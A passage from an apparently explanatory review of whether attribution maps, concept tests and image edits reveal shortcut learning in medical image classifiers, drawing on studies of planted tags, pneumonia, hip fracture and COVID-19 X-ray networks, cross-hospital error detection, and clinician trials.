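| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network against the correct shortcut map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

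All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But the maps of normal networks also resembled the tag-only map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. With the plain gradient, the scores of networks that relied on the tag and networks that ignored it differed by only 0.09, and for dog photographs the normal networks scored higher (0.76) than those that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

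The similarity index may account for part of the false-alarm result. The correct map is almost entirely black, so any mostly black map will partly match it, even one that doesn't highlight the tag. Scoring normal networks' maps of untagged scans against the same target would show how much of the 0.46 to 0.61 is due to the tag.

The maps did not reveal blur. For hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the networks demonstrably relied on the blur. Another table in the appendix, apparently of the same quantity, has values of 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference. The correct map is also less certain for blur than for a tag, because adding blur proves that the network relies on it but not which pixels it uses to detect it. Adebayo and colleagues expected the map to cover the blurred background, but a network could recognise the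 blur from the edge of the hand alone, where the image changes from sharp to blurred.

### Did the maps give any warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their figures don't quite support this. They call a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. By that scale, the values of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods mean that shortcut and normal networks produced clearly different maps of clean scans. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, gave maps that looked much the same.

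The conclusion may still be right in practice, because a hospital that buys a network has no clean version to compare it with, so its staff can't know that the maps ought to look different. The difference may also not come from the tag, since Arun and colleagues found that separately trained networks can produce dissimilar maps without any planted shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have compared normal networks with one another, but they report only averages.

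Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether attribution maps contain signs that a network has learned a shortcut. For each type of artefact, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which group a network belonged to, and tested it on new networks. On one of the two collections of shapes, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time, even for images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers saw nothing in the maps for those images that would alert a person. On the other collection, accuracy for such images was only 59 to 69 per cent.

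So the maps can contain information that people miss, at least for toy images. But the classifier was trained on 140 networks whose status was known, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. A hospital would already have to know about a shortcut to train a classifier this way.

Cardozo and colleagues also object to the similarity index. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, the known-shortcut measure was 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise. The index includes constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values, so different ranges could produce such a gap. The scale from weak to high may therefore not apply across set-ups.

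In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present a method for detecting shortcuts that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. For comparison with the network under test, they train one network on data in which the diagnosis is equally common in both sexes, and another to predict sex. They divide the attribution maps into regions, rank the regions by importance over the whole test set, and check whether the tested network's ranking resembles that of the sex predictor. This replaces inspection of single maps with a statistical test. However, researchers must already suspect that sex is a shortcut and have it recorded for the training patients. Even if both networks rely on the same region, they may be using different features in it.

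### Testing a named concept

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, starts from a concept that the researcher names, and measures whether it affects the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method. To test for a hospital tag, a researcher collects some images with tags and a random set of others, and records one layer's activations for both. A linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept vector, **v**, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, towards the tagged images. For a scan *x* with activations *f*(*x*) and class score *h*, the sensitivity is

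*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the direction of the tag. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 90 of 100 pre-puberty scans, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so 90 tiny effects give the same score as 90 large ones.

Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

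"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Four networks were trained with captions of varying reliability, then tested without captions to see which lost accuracy. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture even when every training caption was correct, so planting a shortcut did not guarantee its use. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty online workers who saw attribution maps instead correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

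In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on hand X-rays, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It had trouble detecting blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of shortcut and normal networks did not differ significantly. This does not show that the scores were the same, but it gives users no reason to expect that testing concepts unrelated to a shortcut will reveal it.

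Software can propose the concepts instead. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and tests each one, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) had more success with a model that handles both images and text. When the model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of its top-ranked concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A long list of candidate concepts is more likely to include the shortcut, but a shortcut such as a blurred background can still be found only if it is on the list.

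### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The network identified dog breeds, so the study doesn't measure how radiologists would judge a medical one. One group knew that the network might rely on a shortcut and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training images with most influence on a prediction, or predictions alone. The median ratings were:

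| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Shortcut network, uninformed | Shortcut network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not reliably reject the shortcut network with any explanation. Informed participants rejected it only with TCAV, giving it a median rating of 2. Among uninformed participants, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median for the shortcut network to 3, one point below the rating for the normal network. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would need a clearer objection. With influential training images, the median was 3 for both networks, which suggests that participants were cautious in general and could not tell the networks apart.

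### Later experiments with planted marks

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in up to 100 per cent of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The mark was equally common in the training and test images, as it would be if both came from one hospital. The networks relied more on the mark as it became more common, yet their AUROC rose to nearly 1. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) avoids this by making its planted noise and squares equally common in both classes of the test set, so relying on them lowers accuracy.

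Sun and colleagues measured how much of the mark fell within the brightest 10 per cent of each attribution map. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the mark, which is consistent with its high false-alarm figure in the hand X-rays. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the output, scored best among the methods that work on an existing network. It found tags very well but did poorly on the thin bright lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own maps, gave the most balanced results. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. Their score requires knowing where the mark is, so it shows that the maps can confirm a suspected shortcut but doesn't show whether they would lead a user to suspect one.

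A small experiment on everyday photographs gave attribution maps a better result. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a network to separate cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile. A normal network was 86.5 per cent accurate on clean images. Birchfield then counted how often each map's brightest point fell inside the corner:

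| Network and test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient in the corner | Grad-CAM in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut, marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut, clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

There were no false alarms here, unlike in Adebayo and colleagues' study. But the two studies used different measures, and a map can be fairly bright over a tag even when its peak is elsewhere.

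The 92 per cent on clean images is the most surprising figure, because those images contain no marker. Birchfield infers from it that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent. This could be right, since a network that identifies automobiles by a white corner may treat a dark corner as evidence of a cat. But Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so an image with no evidence for the class can produce a blank map. For a blank map, common software returns the first cell as the maximum, and that cell is at the top left, where Birchfield put the marker. The chapter gives no count of blank maps. Repeating the experiment with the marker at the bottom right would show which explanation is right.

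### Editing the scan and measuring the output

The check that Adebayo and colleagues used to verify reliance is also useful without any maps. Anyone who suspects that a network relies on a tag can paste one onto a hundred clean scans and count how many predictions change.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, covered the clinically relevant part of chest X-rays and eye photographs and checked whether networks could still classify the images. If a network can still detect glaucoma without the optic disc, it must be using something else, but that may be the mask itself. A mask drawn around an enlarged structure is larger, so its outline can reveal the diagnosis.

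Adding a disease realistically takes an image generator. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray based on a short text request, such as "right upper lobe mass". They applied it to X-rays with no reported abnormality and ran the originals and edited versions through four existing networks. To compare the networks, they converted each score to a percentile of that network's scores on the whole collection.

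Adding one finding raised the scores for others in all four networks. In Ark+, the network least affected overall, an added lung mass raised the scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Percentiles can exaggerate a small effect, because most scores for a rare finding are close to zero and a slightly higher score can exceed many of them. Even so, a lung mass should not make a hernia much more likely.

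If a network mistook masses for pneumonia, a heatmap could easily hide the error, because it would be centred on the mass, which is a plausible place for pneumonia. Adding a mass to a normal X-ray and seeing the pneumonia score rise exposes the error. The change in score also shows the error's direction and size, which a heatmap scaled to its own maximum does not.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on real and edited X-rays together. It was less affected by unrelated findings, and its AUROC on held-out data from the NIH collection and on a Boston collection was 3 to 19 per cent higher than that of a network trained only on real NIH images. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since the new network was trained on 136,000 additional synthetic images. It also had the opposite fault and tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, because each edit had added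 only one.

### When the edit itself misleads

An edit is informative only if it changes what the researcher intended and nothing else. Two radiologists, one still in training, reviewed 800 of the RoentMod images, 400 each. They judged 93 per cent realistic and found the requested disease in 89 to 99 per cent of cases for the six findings that Cooke and colleagues later used. The reviewers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the results look better.

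Unrequested changes are a greater problem. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 per cent of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for each of the other findings. When a network's score for an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the network may be right. Cooke and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the networks' probabilities with how often the radiologists saw each pair of findings together, but this comparison can't correct for changes too subtle for a radiologist to see.

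Restricting the edit to one region helps only if the region is correct. *RadEdit* (2023) examined an automatic method that chooses the region itself, and used it to remove a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) while keeping the chest drain. The chosen region often missed part of the collapse and included the drain. If a network's pneumothorax score fell after such an edit, it would be unclear whether the network had relied on the collapse or the drain. Another edit left a visible gap between diseased lung and the border of the heart, which no patient would have and which a network might react to.

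Cooke and colleagues compared edited X-rays with untouched originals, so traces left by the generator could account for some of the change in scores. A fairer control would run each original through the same generator with a request for a normal chest. The resulting pairs could also show whether an individual channel responds to an added mass or only to traces of the generator.

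## Shortcuts and errors in models moved between real hospitals

A planted tag is easy to study because the researcher knows where it is. Researchers don't know the shortcuts in real hospital data in advance, and they often first notice one when a network does worse on another hospital's scans. They have traced several such failures to their causes, and attribution maps helped much more in some cases than in others.

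### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the scan

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from the two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data, at 34.2 per cent of X-rays, than at the NIH (1.2 per cent) or in Indiana (1.0 per cent). The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

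| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on X-rays from a single hospital did worse at the other training hospital. The networks' lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

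The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) was no better than the others within either hospital, yet its AUROC was 0.931 when the two test sets were pooled. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In almost three quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUROC of 0.861. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, which it could do by recognising the hospital.

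Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of the patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
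| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but the pattern on the pooled test is clear and is the main evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

Zech and colleagues made the activation maps in this study with a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It correctly identified 99.95 per cent of NIH X-rays. Its maps were brightest in the corners, and on individual X-rays they highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the field of view to mark left or right. A pneumonia network could therefore use the token too, but the maps don't show that any did.

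The maps also suggested that the tokens were not essential for identifying the hospital. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in the last layer gave the NIH a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the researchers concluded that most regions of an X-ray carry signs of its origin. They may be right, but the maps are weak evidence for this because every cell's receptive field includes the corners where the tokens lie. Repeating the measurement with the tokens covered would show how well the hospital can be identified from the other regions.

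A network for a single hospital can have the same problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. They noticed only when they reviewed the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one set had black and white inverted and carried distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent), so a pneumonia network could have improved its predictions by recognising which department an image came from.

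### Hip fractures in matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, exposed a shortcut without using attribution maps or a second hospital system. They ran 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals through Inception-v3 with its ImageNet weights and fitted simple models to the features. These predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78 and the model of scanner with an AUROC of 1.00. A separate model given no images, only records such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89.

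The researchers then kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and changed the X-rays they compared them with:

| Comparison X-rays without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

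The model's design may have made this result more likely. Before fitting it, Badgeley and colleagues compressed each image's 2,048 features into ten numbers, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. The compression may have removed the detail needed to detect a thin fracture line. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about this model, but weaker evidence about networks whose filters have been trained on fractures.

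They also retested a network that Gale and colleagues had trained in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That network first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution, and it was trained on about twice as many images. The test was less demanding because it had fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that a fracture detector need not depend on those variables.

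An attribution map might not have revealed the scanner shortcut. A scanner affects contrast and noise across the whole image, including the bone, so a network could recognise the scanner from the same region where a doctor would look for a fracture.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 networks

Attribution maps were more useful in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks on X-rays with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays without it from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between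 the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues report that a DenseNet-121 trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on the Spanish data, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. The network trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset, so drawing the training images from one region had not prevented the drop. The AUROC of simpler networks fell as much. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so patients with the virus but normal-looking lungs can't explain it.

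To find out which parts of the images the networks were using, the researchers made attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or arrows printed on the published figures.

They then tested two of these suspicions by editing scans. They swapped the markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to 50 per cent. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. But the probability for the positive X-ray stayed at about 99 per cent, so its marker was not the network's only evidence. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where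 shoulders tended to be in the positive ones. This raised the score much more than moving most random patches did.

As a further check, the researchers trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the new class. This shows that the generator had changed features they relied on, but not how much each change contributed.

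DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays passed through the chest, worked almost as well on the other dataset. If either feature is related to the diagnosis in both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test. Such a test may also miss the shortcut in networks that raised their scores for one disease when Cooke and colleagues added another to the X-rays, because sick patients tend to have several findings at once in any hospital. Training on edited X-rays still improved AUROC at outside hospitals for five of the six diseases tested, by 1 to 11 per cent.

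### How the shortcuts came to light

Some shortcuts, such as an image's overall sharpness or contrast, have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one such property. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, the property is available as a shortcut. Such shortcuts were available in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Like the maps of the hospital network, the test shows what a classifier could use, but not whether a particular classifier uses it.

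The cases differ in where the decisive evidence came from:

| Shortcut | What showed that it was available | What showed that a diagnostic network used it | Part played by maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia networks | A network that named the hospital | Training sets with different rates of pneumonia | Located the tokens, but in the hospital network |
| Scanner and patient variables, in hip fracture | Models that predicted each variable from the image | Matched comparison patients | None |
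| Markers and positioning, in COVID-19 networks | Average images and the image generator | Swapped markers and moved shoulders | Suggested what to edit |

The COVID-19 study was the only one in which maps of the diagnostic network itself led to the shortcut. The researchers already suspected a shortcut because of how the dataset was assembled and because accuracy had dropped, but the maps narrowed the search to objects that could be edited. According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, Janizek said that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many.

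### Three hospitals and 303,768 decisions

A doctor who receives a single result needs to know whether that result is wrong. In their 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help identify wrong answers when a network moves to a new hospital. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of using convolutional layers, on NIH X-rays. They then tested both models on the NIH test images, 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

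Each combination of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 per network. About 86 per cent of these come from the NIH, so the conclusions about new hospitals rest on only the remaining 14 per cent or so. The researchers counted a finding as flagged when a network's score passed a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

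The networks ranked patients well at the new hospitals. On the findings each pair of sites shared, DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet had detected 42 per cent of the X-rays with oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema there was still 0.83. A hospital can correct this kind of error by using a labelled sample of its own scans to choose a new threshold.

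Chapagai and colleagues first checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the marked area. For the 520 Stanford findings, the transformer's rate was 38.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for DenseNet and 88.8 per cent for radiologists. Over all the findings marked at each site, DenseNet's rate was 48.7 per cent at the NIH, 54.1 per cent at Stanford and 32.7 per cent in Hanoi. The rate depended heavily on the finding. It was 96.4 per cent for an enlarged heart at the NIH, but 5.3 per cent for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. The heart is a large target, whereas the thickening is often a narrow strip along the chest wall.

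### Does heat inside the chest mean a correct answer?

A hospital can't check whether a heatmap hits the disease unless someone has already found the disease. It can check automatically whether the heat falls on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues measured this with anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

The region includes the lungs and heart with a small margin around them. *E* is the share of the heat inside the region divided by the share of the image the region covers. If the region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heat, *E* is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1, and heat concentrated in the corners gives less than 1. Dividing by the region's size accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

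If errors came mainly from markers and borders, wrong flags should have lower enrichment than correct ones. The researchers tested this with an AUROC for error detection, which is the probability that a random correct flag has a higher value than a random wrong one. They compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as how far the score was above the threshold. They also combined confidence with how well the results for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed, and tested whether adding enrichment improved the combination. They fitted the combination on NIH patients and applied it unchanged elsewhere.

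| Error detection among flags | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet: confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet: enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet: change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: confidence alone | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer: enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer: change from adding enrichment | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

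For a detector fitted at the NIH, the study rules out an improvement of more than 0.011 for both flags and missed findings, allowing for sampling error. The largest improvement it measured was 0.0076, for findings the transformer missed at Stanford.

Confidence was a modest but useful guide to which flags were wrong. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the more confident half lowered this to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50 per cent. At the NIH, the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than the full set.

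Enrichment had little to do with whether the answer was right, probably because a confident false alarm also rests on something in the chest. In DenseNet, the full heatmap adds up to the score apart from a constant, so a high score needs a lot of positive evidence somewhere in the image. An old scar or a fold of skin over the lung can provide it, and the heat will then lie on the chest just as it would for a tumour. Among the flags, enrichment was also almost unrelated to confidence, so it measured something the confidence score did not already contain.

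However, the null result applies only to enrichment, a coarse measure that gives the same value to a heatmap over the diseased lung and one over the healthy lung. A finer measure might do better, such as whether the heatmap highlights the part of the chest where the flagged finding normally occurs. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one summary of the maps and suggest that disagreement between attribution methods might behave differently.

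### Why the relation reversed

The combination fitted at the NIH gave DenseNet's enrichment a slightly negative weight, because flags with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong a little more often there. In Hanoi such flags were right more often, so the detector gave lower ratings to the more reliable flags, and adding enrichment made it perform worse. Results from two other attribution methods, SHAP and LIME (which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output), changed in the same direction, so the problem isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

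Much of the reversal may come from the mix of findings. For example, suppose that every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9, that every flag for infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) has 1.4, and that two hospitals each have 100 flags of both kinds:

| | Correct heart flags | Correct infiltration flags | Error-detection AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 | 40 | 0.45 |
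| Hospital B | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

Enrichment is the same for every flag within a finding, so it contains no information about errors there. Yet it seems slightly misleading in the first hospital and quite useful in the second.

The real data have some of this structure. In Hanoi, DenseNet's median enrichment was 1.94 for heart flags and 1.33 for infiltration flags. DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 X-rays in the Hanoi set had that label, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed the findings separately, enrichment's median AUROC for detecting errors was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance.

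Label quality could also contribute. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label. Some apparent false alarms in the NIH set are probably real findings that the labels missed. The network was right in those cases, so its heatmaps would look like those for other correct flags. The Hanoi X-rays were also all taken from back to front, while 38 per cent of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

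Refitting the detector on labelled scans from Hanoi corrected the sign of the weight, but enrichment still brought no clear benefit for flags. It helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the error-detection AUROC by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi, 0.030 for DenseNet at Stanford and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. High enrichment signalled a possible miss, because a narrowly missed disease leaves concentrated evidence in the chest that falls just short of the threshold, while a healthy X-ray leaves only scattered traces. The researchers added the local refitting after their planned analysis, so these gains need confirmation.

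The heatmaps passed the randomisation test, which suggests that they were related to what the networks had learned, despite the poor results. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test the maps with doctors, so the results don't show whether doctors would find them useful. A radiologist might notice that the heat lies on a healthy part of the lung, which enrichment can't measure.

### Finding an artefact and catching an error

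The COVID-19 and cross-hospital studies seem to disagree about whether attribution maps are useful because they tested different uses. DeGrave and colleagues looked for a feature that recurred across many scans. A marker in the corner is easy to recognise as irrelevant, like the rulers and gel in the feature maps of skin photographs, and they could then move it and measure the effect. Chapagai and colleagues asked whether the map for a single X-ray indicates that the model was wrong to flag it.

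A network can also rely on a shortcut without making an error. At the hospitals where a COVID-19 network was trained, relying on a marker gave almost perfect results, so a map centred on the marker would usually have accompanied a correct answer. Errors can also occur without any artefact, as when a network mistakes a scar for a tumour.

At every site, fewer than 3 per cent of DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, while at least 47 per cent were wrong. Even if every flag with an enrichment below 1 had been wrong, an alarm for misplaced heat would have caught at most about 6 per cent of the errors.

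Heatmap statistics over many patients might still reveal a change. DenseNet's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare. In Hanoi, the same was true for four of ten findings, and the transformer's maps shifted in both directions. DenseNet's average AUROC fell at Stanford but rose in Hanoi, so a hospital that noticed such a shift would still need labelled scans to tell whether the network had become less accurate.

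## What happens when people use the pictures

Heatmaps might still help doctors catch errors that the enrichment score of Chapagai and colleagues missed, or might make them trust a network too readily. Researchers test this by giving people the pictures and a task with a right answer. Asking clinicians for their opinion is not enough, because they usually like explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found that they did.

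### Predicting a channel's response

Someone who understands a channel should be able to predict which images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet and everyday photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw a set of reference images for one channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either images synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues or real photographs from ImageNet. Both types of set included images showing what activates the channel most and images showing what activates it least.

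In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 91 per cent with photographs. Those who knew CNNs well did not do significantly better than the others.

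The test was easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. It also favoured photographs as references, since the correct answer was a strongly activating photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict responses to natural images, which is also what a user of a diagnostic network needs. But the experiment did not test moderate activations, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that a channel's extremes can leave its other responses, including moderate ones, undetermined.

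Real photographs also can't separate features that always occur together, as synthesised images are meant to do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore made the task harder. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different place in each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The study used 323 online workers in all, with 50 for each kind of reference in the main comparison.

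| References | Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthesised images had no advantage in the task that should have suited them best. They raised accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with having no references, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63 per cent of the time. Lack of effort probably does not explain this, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online workers. The fixed size of the covering square may have limited everyone's accuracy, since it could cover only part of the relevant feature or several features at once.

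Neither study used scans or clinicians, and most of the viewers were lay people. A radiologist might recognise a feature in a set of mammogram patches that a lay person would miss. But X-rays resemble one another far more than photographs do, so nine strongly activating X-rays would share much besides the feature that matters. The pathologists in Gustav and colleagues' study named synthesised images of tissue but did not predict activations. The experts who named channels for DeepMiner could have taken such a test by choosing which of two new patches activated a channel they had just named.

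### A sound model and a biased one

The most informative experiment on heatmaps is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, is the university's account of it. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

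Each clinician assessed two patients without a model, three with a sound model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the models' predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias.

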